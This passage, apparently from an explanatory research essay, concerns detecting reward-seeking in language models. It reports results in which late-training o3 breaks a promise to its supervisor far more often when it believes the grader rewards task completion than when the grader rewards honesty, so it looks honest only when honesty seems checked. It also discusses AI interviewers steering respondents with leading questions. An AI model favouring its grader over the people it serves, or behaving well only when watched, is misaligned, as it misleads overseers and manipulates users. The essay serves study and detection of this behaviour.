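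Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

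In another task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest to someone who sees it only when it believes the grader is checking for honesty. An interviewer with the same disposition could pass a review of its questions for the same reason.

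To adapt the method, a developer could teach one copy of the interviewer that its grader rewards predictable replies while respondents want questions that leave every answer open. The other copy would learn that the grader rewards open questions while respondents like being guided to an answer. If 60% of the first copy's questions were leading and 20% of the second's, the 40-point gap would measure how much the interviewer favors its grader's preferences over those of respondents. Leading questions might be rare in both copies, so the developer should also follow Højmark and colleagues in comparing log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of leading questions to other questions. On that scale, a fall from 5% to 1% is nearly as large as a fall from 60% to 20% (1.65 against 1.79). The developer could also start by testing something harmless, such as whether questions begin with "how" or "what",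 since a model might avoid leading questions for unrelated reasons.

A null result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues say that finding no effect on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up was poor. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the planted beliefs during harder tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first reported attempt to repeat the o3 result on another model, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the planted beliefs may not have had enough influence on its behaviour.

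Even if the test works perfectly, it could miss an interviewer that steers. Reinforcement learning can make leading questions more common just because they score better, even in a model that never reasons about its grader. That model would ask leading questions at the same rate in both copies, so the gap would be zero. The developer would need the randomized comparison to detect the steering.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

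Developers often train a model on many kinds of task so that it won't rely on tricks that work in only one. This variety may encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader's preferences scores well in many settings, so they expect models to rely on it more as reinforcement learning continues.

Training on varied interviews might add to this. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 conversations. If all of them are job interviews, the model gets 10,000 chances to learn which wordings make job-seekers predictable. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of interview, the model gets only 100 chances to learn a trick that works in just one kind. It still gets 10,000 chances to learn the habit of working out which replies its grader could predict, because that habit is useful in every kind. This assumes that the habit carries over between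 kinds of interview and scores better than the alternatives. Honest interviewing skills might carry over too, in which case variety would strengthen both.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help settle whether training on varied topics favours reward-seeking, which nobody seems to have tested on interviewers. A developer could train one interviewer on a single topic and another on many, with the same total number of conversations, then apply Højmark and colleagues' test to both at several points in training. If the two didn't differ, the topics might have been too similar for variety to matter, since the same loaded phrases can earn reward in polls, job interviews and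 market research.
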